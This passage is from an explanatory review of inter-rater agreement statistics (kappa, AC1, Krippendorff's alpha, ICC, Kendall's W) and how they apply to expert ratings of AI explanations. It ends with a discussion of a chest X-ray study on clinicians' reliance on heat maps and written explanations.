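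Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the simulation defined "true reliability" by the same coin-flipping model that produced AC1, so AC1 was bound to do well. They also point out that 2*q*(1 − *q*) is how often two unrelated raters with the same habits would *disagree*, which is an odd quantity to subtract from observed agreement.

Two examples show a weakness of AC1. In both, two raters each say "yes" 90% of the time. If their answers are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items, kappa is 0, and AC1 is 0.78. If they never say "no" to the same item, which is the most they can disagree at those rates, they still agree on 80% of items. Kappa falls to −0.11, but AC1 is still 0.76. A researcher who saw only AC1 could not tell that the raters never agreed on a "no".

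The same thing happened in Gwet's own example. One rater said that two people lacked the trait, and the other said that five others did. The raters agreed very often, but they never agreed that someone lacked the trait.

Oddly, kappa can also rise when two raters' overall preferences are further apart, because this lowers the agreement expected by chance. If radiologist A had chosen the AI and B the human in all 15 disagreements in the second table, kappa would have risen slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35.

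Gwet's argument also depends on every item having a true category. That is the case when raters judge whether an explanation puts the pneumonia in the wrong lung. But when radiologists choose the explanation they prefer, there may be no right answer for a confident rater to know.

#### Agreement on each answer

Much of this dispute is about how to summarise a small table in one number, and researchers can avoid the problem by reporting agreement on each answer separately. For the AI's explanations:

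agreement on AI = 2 × both chose AI / (times A chose AI + times B chose AI)

In the second table this is 160 / 175 = 91%. The same calculation for the human explanations gives 10 / 25 = 40%.

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Agreement on AI | 86% | 91% |
| Agreement on human | 84% | 40% |

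The last two rows explain the others. In the second table, the radiologists agree that the AI's explanations are usually better, but when one of them makes an exception, the other usually doesn't. The agreement on AI may matter most to a hospital choosing a single kind of explanation for every case, while the 40% matters more to a developer who wants to learn from the cases where the AI did worse.

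Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting several other figures alongside kappa. One is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, 2 × Po − 1. It only rescales percentage agreement, so it is 0.70 for both tables. Another is the highest kappa the raters could have reached given how often each chose each answer. This is 0.86 in the second table, so differences in how often the radiologists chose each answer explain little of the low kappa.

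### Scales, rankings and larger groups

Cohen's kappa covers two raters who sort items into categories. Other kinds of judgement need other statistics:

| What the experts give | Number of raters | Usual statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with no order | Two | Cohen's kappa |
| Steps on a scale | Two | Weighted kappa |
| Categories with no order | Three or more, the same number for each item | Fleiss' kappa |
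| Any of these, with some ratings missing | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | Intraclass correlation |
| Rankings | Two or more | Kendall's W |

#### Weighted kappa

On a five-point scale of usefulness, ratings of 4 and 5 are closer than ratings of 1 and 5, but ordinary kappa counts both as disagreements. Weighted kappa gives partial credit. The researcher assigns each combination of ratings a weight between 0 and 1, then uses the weighted totals in the usual formula:

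weighted kappa = (weighted Po − weighted Pe) / (1 − weighted Pe)

Linear weights reduce the credit by the same amount for every step between the ratings, while quadratic weights reduce it slowly at first and then faster. On a five-point scale, the credit for ratings one step apart is 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic ones.

The value of kappa can depend heavily on how disagreements are weighted. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg whom two neurologists had rated on a four-step scale from "certain" to "doubtful, unlikely, or definitely not" multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same rating for only 43% of patients, but most of their disagreements were one step apart. For these data, ordinary kappa is 0.21, linear weighted kappa 0.38 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.52. Researchers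 should therefore choose the weights before seeing the ratings, based on how serious each disagreement would be.

#### Fleiss' kappa

When more than two experts rate each item, Fleiss' kappa counts agreement among all possible pairs of raters. If four of five radiologists prefer the AI's explanation, the five form ten pairs, and six of those pairs agree, so agreement on that item is 0.6. For *r* raters, of whom *r*ₖ choose category *k*:

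agreement on one item = sum over categories of *r*ₖ(*r*ₖ − 1) / *r*(*r* − 1)

Po is the share of rater pairs who agree, averaged over all items. Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. Suppose the five radiologists split 5–0, 4–1, 1–4 and 0–5 on four items. Po is (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.8. Half of the choices went to the AI, so Pe is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

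Different people can rate different items, but every item needs the same number of raters. The prevalence problem remains, and when there are several categories, it can affect just one of them without being obvious from the overall kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* therefore advises researchers to calculate kappa for each category as well.

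#### Krippendorff's alpha

Experts are busy, and some will skip items. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this, and works with categories, scales or numerical scores. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each mismatch counts as 1 for categories and as the squared difference for numerical scores, so a 2 and a 5 count as a disagreement of 9. The expected disagreement comes from pooling all the ratings and pairing them at random. In the second table above, the observed disagreement is 0.15 and the expected is 0.22, which gives an alpha of 0.32. Alpha therefore has the same prevalence problem as kappa.

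In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) recommend alpha over Fleiss' kappa when ratings are missing or the categories have an order. They caution that alpha does not distinguish a consistently strict rater from an erratic one.

#### The intraclass correlation

Tinsley and Weiss, in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, separate agreement from reliability, a distinction that is central to numerical scores. If one doctor always scores explanations two points lower than another, they never agree, but they rank the explanations in the same order, so their scores are perfectly reliable in that sense. An ordinary correlation between their scores would be 1 and would not show the two-point gap.

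The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into parts. Some of it comes from real differences between the explanations, some from raters being generally strict or lenient, and the rest is unexplained:

ICC for agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

ICC for consistency = item variance / (item variance + remaining variance)

Suppose the three variances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The ICC is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.50 for agreement and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 for consistency. Both figures are for a single doctor's scores. If researchers use the average score of five doctors, the rater and remaining variances are divided by five, and the ICC for agreement becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.12) = 0.83.

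A paper that reports "an ICC of 0.83" may thus be describing doctors whose individual scores are not very dependable. Geijer and colleagues say researchers must answer four questions before calculating an ICC:

- Did the same raters score every item?
- Do the raters stand for a larger group of experts, or only for themselves?
- Will the study use single scores or averages?
- Does it matter whether the scores are equal, or only whether they rise and fall together?

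The ICC has a problem like the prevalence problem, in that it can be low when the explanations in a study are all about equally good, even if the doctors are no more erratic. For example, if the item variance were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the ICC for agreement would be 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.14.

#### Kendall's W

When experts rank explanations from best to worst, Kendall's W measures how similar the rankings are. For each explanation, the researcher adds up the ranks it received. If everyone agrees, these totals are far apart, and if the rankings cancel out, they are equal. With *m* raters and *n* explanations, and *S* as the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their average:

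W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Suppose three doctors rank a written explanation, a heat map and a set of similar old films. The written explanation gets ranks 1, 1 and 2, the heat map 2, 3 and 1, and the old films 3, 2 and 3. The totals are 4, 6 and 8, so *S* is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and *W* is 96 / (9 × 24) = 0.44.

W runs from 0 to 1, but three doctors who ranked at random would have an average W of 0.33, and two would have an average of 0.5. The 0.44 in this example corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.17 between pairs of doctors' rankings. The correlation is easier to interpret because it averages 0 when doctors rank at random.

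### "Fair", "moderate" and other labels

Many papers translate kappa into words, usually with the scale that Landis and Koch published:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis data. They had no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 was good enough for any purpose. Other statisticians have set different cutoffs. Kowalska and colleagues note that the dog specialists' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on two others.

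The label also depends on features of the study that have little to do with the experts. In the invented tables, the radiologists' agreement is "substantial" when their choices are balanced and "fair" when they mostly choose the AI. The neurologists' agreement is "fair" without weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights.

Researchers often apply the same labels to AC1, which makes matters worse. Agreement in the second table is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability coefficients* gives a real example from the diagnosis of schizoid personality disorder, where one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). The paper concludes in favour of AC1. Vach and Gerke reply that the labels were meant only for kappa, and that using them for a statistic with systematically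 higher values makes unreliable ratings look better than they are. They are plainly right about the labels, whatever the merits of AC1.

No single scale for interpreting kappa suits every use. A "substantial" kappa might be high enough for choosing between two screen layouts but too low for deciding which explanations contain a dangerous error. Geijer and colleagues make the same point about radiology, where agreement that is sufficient in one setting may not be in another.

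### How precise the figure is

A kappa from 100 pairs is an estimate, and another 100 pairs would give a different one. Cohen's original formula for its standard error was:

standard error = √(Po(1 − Po) / number of items) / (1 − Pe)

This formula treats Pe as known, although researchers estimate it from the same ratings. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected this with a longer formula, which statistical software now applies. For the second table, the longer formula lowers the standard error from 0.16 to 0.13.

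The corrected 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.84 for the first table and 0.05 to 0.58 for the second. The second interval is wide because the radiologists chose the human's explanation so rarely that a few different choices would have changed kappa substantially. It ranges from almost no agreement beyond chance to "moderate" agreement. The AC1 of 0.81 has a narrower interval, 0.71 to 0.91, but that doesn't make it a more accurate estimate of what kappa measures.

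The number of items needed therefore depends on how the answers divide. To estimate kappa to within 0.1 either way, researchers would need about 200 pairs if the choices looked like the first table and about 700 if they looked like the second. They can use fewer if they only need to show that kappa exceeds some minimum. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy of Hip and Knee Prostheses*, for example, reports a planned sample of 59 scans to test kappa against 0.50 with 90% power. A test against zero is much easier to pass, but passing it shows only that the raters agreed more than they would by chance.

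For Fleiss' kappa, an early formula for the standard error is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement. Gwet warns against using it for confidence intervals, and Geijer and colleagues recommend a bootstrap instead. If several items come from the same patient, the bootstrap should resample patients instead of items. Kowalska and colleagues pooled dogs' left and right eyes, accounting for the fact that both came from the same dog, and found a kappa of 0.6, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.79.

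More items cannot make up for having too few raters. In *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), Gwet points out that the usual variance formulas account for the choice of items but not of raters. The intervals above therefore describe how well A and B would agree on other X-rays, not how well two other radiologists would. Geijer and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 30 varied items and three raters for calculating an ICC, but three radiologists are still a very small sample of the profession.

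### What a report must state

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, complains that many studies use the wrong statistic or leave out what readers need to interpret it. "Kappa was 0.32", for example, could describe experts who agree on 60% of items or on 95%. To make the figure interpretable, researchers should report:

- **The ratings themselves.** For two raters and two answers, the full table takes four numbers, and readers can calculate any statistic from it. For larger studies, the percentage agreement and each rater's share of each answer are the minimum.
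- **The exact statistic.** This includes the weights for a weighted kappa, the version of the ICC, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the data.
- **Who rated what.** Readers need the number of items and raters, the raters' specialties, how many ratings are missing, and whether every expert saw every item.
- **Whether the raters worked independently.** If they discussed the items first, their agreement partly measures the discussion.
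- **The treatment of ties.** If researchers drop every pair that either expert called equal, they remove many of the hardest choices and will probably raise the agreement.
- **A confidence interval,** and whether it allows for different items, different raters or both.

Two sentences would cover most of this for the second table: "For each of 100 X-rays, two chest radiologists independently chose between an AI's explanation and a colleague's, with no ties allowed and no ratings missing. Both chose the AI's 80 times and the colleague's 5 times, and they disagreed on the other 15, 9 in one direction and 6 in the other (kappa 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.58, accounting for the sampling of X-rays but not of radiologists)."

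## How far experts agree about explanations, and what disagreement means

Published figures for agreement about explanations are mostly low, and many of the raters aren't experts in the subject. Four studies with very different raters show the range.

In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model explains veiled misogyny in online comments better when it can look up background material. Two of the researchers rated the explanations without knowing which version of the system had produced them. One specialises in online misogyny and the other is a master's student in data science, though the paper calls both experts. They picked the best explanation of each comment and scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for "faithfulness", meaning how well the comment and the retrieved material supported them. This measure is closer to explanation correctness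 than to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

Other studies use lay people. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) had 14 people choose between two explanations answering a complaint about the Spotify app, one by ChatGPT and one by software engineers. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 people online to rank three explanations of why an AI fact-checker was unsure about a claim.

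Only one of the four panels consisted entirely of domain experts. Its three dermatologists scored an AI's explanations from 1 to 5 for a trial of AI advice on skin disease, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Raters | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescenzi and colleagues | One domain expert, one student | Is the explanation supported? (634 explanations) | Cohen's kappa 0.42 to 0.71 |
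| Crescenzi and colleagues | The same two | Which explanation is best? (200 comments) | Cohen's kappa 0.29 (Italian), 0.33 (English) |
| Obaidi and colleagues | 14 lay users | AI's or engineers' explanation? (58 pairs) | Fleiss' kappa 0.16 |
| Sun and colleagues | 12 lay people | Rank three explanations on five criteria (40 claims) | Kendall's W 0.002 to 0.494 |
| Xu and colleagues | Three dermatologists | How correct is the explanation? | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
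| Xu and colleagues | The same three | How much does it support diagnosis? | Fleiss' kappa 0.37 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and statistics differ. The fact-checking figures may not measure agreement between people. Three people ranked the explanations for each claim, and three random rankings would give an average W of 0.33, far above most of the reported values. The most likely reason is that each figure pools the rankings for ten different claims. If so, it measures whether the same system consistently ranked best across claims, and three people could agree perfectly about every claim but still produce a W near zero if the best-ranked system kept changing.

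### Figures from clinicians and lawyers

Agreement among doctors can be lower still. Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, had seven language models explain 23 pathology reports to a new trainee doctor. Five pathologists and three other clinicians scored the explanations without knowing which model had written them. The highest single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) for any model was 0.138 among the pathologists and 0.226 among the clinicians. The five-point scale may have lowered agreement, because raters had to weigh medical errors against the need for rewording in a single score.

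In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), three clinicians compared 50 pairs of explanations. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.04 on quality of reasoning, 0.18 on usefulness for taking action, and −0.06 on faithfulness. On faithfulness, one clinician rated 45 of the 50 pairs as ties and another rated none as ties. Nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model just by reading it, so the clinician with 45 ties may have given the most defensible answers.

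Legal studies often have the opposite problem, where raters nearly always give the same score. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checking for steps of legal reasoning agreed exactly on 97% of items, yet kappa was 0.14. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports identical scores for 83.7% of explanations and a kappa of 0.31. Its evaluators saw only explanations of correct predictions, which probably removed many of the worst explanations. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts rated an AI's account of the issues in court judgments. They gave identical scores 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the question, and Gwet's AC2, a weighted version of AC1, never fell below 0.93. The experts agreed that the AI's work was good, but the set had too few bad items to show whether they would agree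 on which ones were bad.

### Do factual questions draw more agreement?

We might expect raters to agree more about facts than about preferences, which depend partly on taste. The fairest test uses the same raters and explanations for both, as Crescenzi and colleagues did, and their results fit this pattern. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because raters had three possible scores for support but up to six answers for preference (four explanations, "tie" and "none"), and two of the four explanations might be almost the same. Crescenzi and colleagues also don't explain why the overall Italian kappa for support, 0.505, is lower than the kappa for every type of explanation included in it.

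The dermatologists' figures differ by only 0.05, too little to support any pattern. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more support. Raters with mental health backgrounds answered yes-or-no questions about chatbots' replies to people in crisis, such as whether the chatbot had asked about self-harm. Their kappa was 0.697. They had practised on 100 examples and could discuss difficult cases, so some of that agreement came from training and discussion.

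Other results contradict the pattern. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians judged answers to questions about diabetes. The single-rater ICC was 0.087 for clinical accuracy but 0.324 for both empathy and actionability. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) reports that four physicians' average ratings of AI health summaries had an ICC of 0.653 for relevance and −0.088 for whether the reasoning was justifiable. The paper attributes the negative figure to each physician applying their own strict standard. That can't be the whole reason, because this version of the ICC ignores differences in the physicians' overall strictness. Either the physicians ranked the summaries differently or the summaries hardly differed.

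Experts can also reach fair agreement on preference questions. In Obaidi and colleagues' study, eight requirements engineers, whose job is to specify what software should do, chose between AI-written and human-written specifications, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.49. The engineers were choosing specifications in their own field, while the 14 lay users were choosing explanations, so expertise may not account for the difference in agreement.

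Raters seem to agree more when they can check the answer and when the items they rate differ; whether the question is factual seems to matter less. If nearly every answer about diabetes is accurate, small disagreements about accuracy will outweigh the real differences between answers, but raters can easily tell a cold answer from a kind one.

### Why experts disagree

A low kappa looks the same whatever caused it, but researchers can often find the cause by looking at who disagreed and about what.

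Some raters are careless, so Sun and colleagues gave each participant two attention checks along with the ten real tasks and removed anyone who failed. When the raters are doctors, researchers can show them a few items twice. A doctor who keeps contradicting her earlier choices is either careless or unable to tell the explanations apart. Carelessness is more likely if her colleagues choose consistently on the same items. Researchers should remove careless ratings under a rule they set in advance.

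Removing raters because they disagree with the others is harder to justify. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651 with all six experts, and 0.786 without two of them, one biased towards low scores and the other towards high. Comparing each rater's average score with the others' is a good way to find strict and lenient raters, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Removing the most unusual raters will also nearly always raise agreement.

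Vague instructions make raters answer different questions. The clinicians who disagreed about faithfulness, for example, plainly had different ideas of what counted as a tie. In a pilot round, raters can explain their choices to each other and discover that they understood the task differently. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, studied AI systems that highlight the passages behind a predicted human-rights violation. Four legal experts independently judged three court decisions, met to resolve their disagreements and rewrote the guidelines, then repeated this with nine more decisions in three rounds. Since a single expert made all the final judgements, the study can't show whether the new guidelines would have made experts agree.

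Breaking a judgement into smaller parts can also help experts agree. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that legal reviewers' agreement on correctness improved by 11% when they checked each point separately instead of scoring the whole answer.

Crescenzi and colleagues discussed their disagreements, clarified the guidelines and rated the disputed cases again. Kappa rose to 0.925 for Italian and 0.702 for English. These figures don't show how well two new raters would agree, because the pair re-rated only the cases they had just discussed. Researchers need to test the clarified guidelines on new items to show that they helped.

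Sometimes raters disagree because the item is ambiguous. If an X-ray is blurred, a sentence about "possible early pneumonia" may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Disagreement is then concentrated on particular items, even among raters who usually agree, and the same rater may answer differently on a second viewing. A later CT scan might settle the question. If nothing can, researchers should report how many raters gave each answer.

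Experts can also differ because of their training or values. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, infectious disease specialists and emergency physicians favoured different explanations, which may reflect how each group works. Such differences largely persist from case to case. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from four people who had judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their judgements. Kappa between pairs of them was only 0.31 to 0.41. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, a program matched a single answer to the right person 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. When it averaged 50 answers from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Some of the differences were only writing habits, such as length, so the result doesn't prove that the four people applied different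 standards.

Kawai and colleagues suggest tailoring AI systems to the preferences of institutions and individual doctors. This would help only if each doctor's preferences were stable, which their study did not test.

### Adjudication, majority vote or every judgement

In adjudication, another expert settles the disputed cases. This suits questions with a right answer, such as whether an explanation names the correct lung, if the adjudicator has better knowledge or evidence than the raters. Cai and colleagues' raters took difficult cases to two clinical psychology experts with doctorates. Researchers should still report how often the raters agreed before adjudication, since it removes every disagreement from the final data.

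A majority vote also suits questions with a right answer, if the raters are usually right and tend to make different mistakes. If three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that all three make.

A majority vote exaggerates how strongly experts prefer one explanation to another. Suppose that, in every case, each radiologist has a 60% chance of preferring the written explanation to the heat map. The majority of three radiologists will prefer it in 65% of cases, and the majority of 11 in 75%, though no individual's preference is any stronger. Cai and colleagues used majority votes of three to compare 1,200 pairs of explanations, and described the agreement as acceptable without giving a figure, so readers can't tell how many wins were unanimous rather than two to one.

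When raters have a real difference of opinion, researchers should keep every judgement and report the results by specialty or with a mixed model.

### What averaging several raters can repair

As with the ICC, the average of several raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain for any number of raters *k* and any single-rater reliability *r*:

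reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A single-rater reliability of 0.4 becomes 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 for the average of three raters. Kawai and colleagues' figures also follow this formula. The pathologists' 0.138 becomes 0.444 for the average of five raters, and the clinicians' 0.226 becomes about 0.47 for the average of three. To reach 0.8, researchers would need six raters if single-rater reliability were 0.4, but 25 if it were 0.138, as it was for the pathologists.

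Xu and colleagues averaged their three dermatologists' scores and classed an explanation as "high" quality if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for both correctness and informativeness, and "low" otherwise. If the kappas of 0.42 and 0.37 were single-rater reliabilities, the averages would have reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.64.

A reliability of about 0.67 leaves many explanations in the wrong group. If explanations were sorted on a single score that followed a bell curve centred on the cut-off, a panel of three dermatologists would put about 20% of them on a different side from a very large panel of similar dermatologists. A second panel of three would sort about 27% differently from the first. The actual error could be smaller if most scores were far from the cut-off of 3, or larger because an explanation had to pass on two scores.

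These errors shrink any difference between the groups. If good explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 10 points more than bad ones, and a fifth of each group belonged in the other, the measured difference would be only 6 points. So a small or missing difference between "high" and "low" explanations is weak evidence that quality doesn't matter. Researchers can lose less information by analysing the average scores directly. They can also check whether the result holds when they leave out explanations close to the cut-off.

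Treating kappa as the reliability in this formula is only an approximation. With two categories, Fleiss' kappa is close to an intraclass correlation (ICC), but on a five-point scale it counts a one-point difference as full disagreement. The dermatologists' scores may therefore be more reliable than their kappas suggest. If the true single-rater reliability were 0.6, the average of three would reach 0.82. However, the formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all three dermatologists overrate fluent text, averaging their scores will not remove that error. An ICC calculated from the original scores would take the size of disagreements into account, but it would not correct for shared errors.

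### Wrong together, or divided with a common leaning

High agreement doesn't show that raters are right, because people with the same training can make the same mistakes. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, so they must often have agreed on a wrong answer. To measure accuracy, researchers need an outside standard, such as a biopsy result or errors they planted in the explanations.

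An average preference can be meaningful even when agreement is low. Suppose every radiologist prefers written explanations in 70% of cases, but the exceptions are random and independent for each radiologist. Two radiologists will then agree on 58% of cases, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa will be zero. The 70% preference is still real, and a hospital that must choose one format for everyone could use it. But one radiologist's choice wouldn't help the hospital predict a colleague's choice for the same case.

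The three clinicians who compared 50 pairs came close to this. Their kappa for the quality of the reasoning was only 0.04, but all three leaned the same way, by 38 choices to 8, 30 to 20 and 30 to 3. The paper also reports that when two raters both chose a side, they agreed 68% of the time, only slightly more than the 64% or so expected from unrelated choices with these leanings.

An average preference still needs to be compared with what random choices would produce. Crescenzi and colleagues' raters favoured explanations that used retrieved material over those that didn't by 88 to 18 in Italian and 86 to 27 in English. But each comment had up to three explanations that used retrieval and only one that didn't, so random choices would have favoured retrieval about two thirds of the time. The actual shares were 83% and 76%, which still suggests a preference, though a smaller one than the raw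 counts do. In Sun and colleagues' study, two of the three explanations came from the new method. One of these two ranked first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% of the time for helpfulness, compared with the 67% expected from random rankings.

In Obaidi and colleagues' study, lay users chose the engineers' explanations 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.004), but their test treats all 812 choices as independent. With 14 people judging each pair and a kappa of 0.16, the choices carry about as much information as 812 / (1 + 13 × 0.16) = 264 independent ones. With that sample size, the engineers' 55% share has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 61%, so users might have no overall preference on a new set of complaints.

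## Experiments on clinicians' decisions with heat maps, feature scores and short texts

Experts may not make better decisions with the explanation most of them prefer. Kayser and colleagues could test this in their chest X-ray experiment because they collected preferences and decisions from the same people.

### One AI presented as four

The 85 participants in Kayser and colleagues' study ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists, mostly in Britain and Romania. None was a specialist radiologist, but all had some training in reading chest X-rays, and the researchers had screened them with a quiz on three films. They wanted people who knew enough to question the AI but would still pay attention to it.

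Each participant read 80 films, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's prediction alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation of about one sentence, or with both. One model made all the predictions and was right on 70% of the films in every condition, but participants believed they were using four different models. For each film the AI named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The order of the conditions was random, and the most accurate fifth of participants earned double pay.

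Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether the AI's finding was really there. They also scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7, and their scores were averaged. When the AI was wrong, they scored how well the explanation pointed out features of the film that would be relevant to the AI's diagnosis. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis could therefore score highly if the details it described were really on the film.

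The standard was somewhat uncertain, so some of the advice counted as "wrong" was arguable. Kayser and colleagues dropped films on which one radiologist had marked a finding "definitely present" and another "not present", but kappa between pairs of radiologists was still only 0.45 to 0.50.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median correctness score, which gives four combinations:

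| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the poor explanation helps the doctor spot the AI's mistake | Misleading: true details make a wrong diagnosis believable |
| **Right advice** | Confusing: the poor explanation casts doubt on a right diagnosis | Convincing: true details support a right diagnosis |

In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. Participants were more likely to accept this diagnosis with an explanation than without one. In one confusing case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs), but its explanations were poor and participants did worse than with the AI's diagnosis alone.

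A more correct explanation therefore helps when the advice is right and does harm when the advice is wrong. Kayser and colleagues call the revealing and convincing combinations "insightful", because the quality of the explanation matches that of the advice, and call the other two "deceptive".

### The favourite format was the least safe with wrong advice

After the last film, participants ranked the four versions of the AI:

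| Format | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Combined | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| AI-only support | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Written explanations had the best average rank, mainly because hardly any participants ranked them last, although slightly more ranked the combined format first. Participants also thought the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, when the two were equally accurate.

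Their decisions did not follow these preferences. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with only a written explanation than with the combined format, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map.

This didn't show in the overall figure because written explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time when they had a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Agreeing more often helps when the AI is right. For example, when correct advice came with a less correct explanation, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map. The advice was correct for 70% of the films, so an average gain of about 3 points on those would cancel out a loss of 7.3 points on the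 rest.

These comparisons are between explanation formats, so they don't show what a written explanation adds to AI advice alone. Kayser and colleagues report that participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with one of the more correct written explanations than when it came with none. Over-reliance should be worst with this misleading combination.

#### What the combined format can offer

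The combined format did best when the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice. In those cases, the statistical model's estimated accuracy was about 84% for the combined format, 79% for heat maps, 77% for AI-only support and 76.5% for written explanations. The combined format's 6.3-point lead over AI-only support remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the study's other differences did not, and the evidence for the losses with written explanations was weaker even before correction (p < 0.05, against p < 0.005 for that lead).

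A hospital that installed the combined format could not expect the 6.3-point gain overall, because it occurred only when advice and explanation matched. Nobody can tell whether they match until the right diagnosis is known. When they didn't match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with the combined format, though the second drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Across all the films, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

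The result is more useful to developers, because it suggests that a good explanation system gives visibly worse explanations when the AI is wrong. Developers can check for this before running a trial with doctors by having radiologists score explanations of right and wrong predictions, as they did here, and comparing the two sets of scores. A language model trained to write fluent radiology prose for any diagnosis it is given might do badly on this check.

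Participants also took longer when the AI support included an explanation. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film with AI-only support, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The two formats with text therefore added about 20% to the time per film, but made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

### Do clinicians know when an explanation has helped them?

When participants rank explanation formats at the end of a study, they judge each format in general, but they might still be able to tell which individual explanations helped them. Kayser and colleagues therefore also asked, after each film, how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right. Participants rated written explanations the most useful in every situation the researchers examined, including when the participants' own decisions were wrong.

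Participants rated explanations as more useful when their own decisions were right. They also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, which was usually right, so agreement may partly explain this link. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, which suggests that a bad map had sometimes alerted them to the error. Ratings of written explanations did not show this pattern.

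Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in how closely perceived usefulness tracked accuracy. People liked written explanations best and did worst with them when the advice was wrong, but the study doesn't show that they are worse at telling when text has helped them than when other formats have. They may simply rate text higher, whether or not it has helped.

#### Ten clinicians who responded differently

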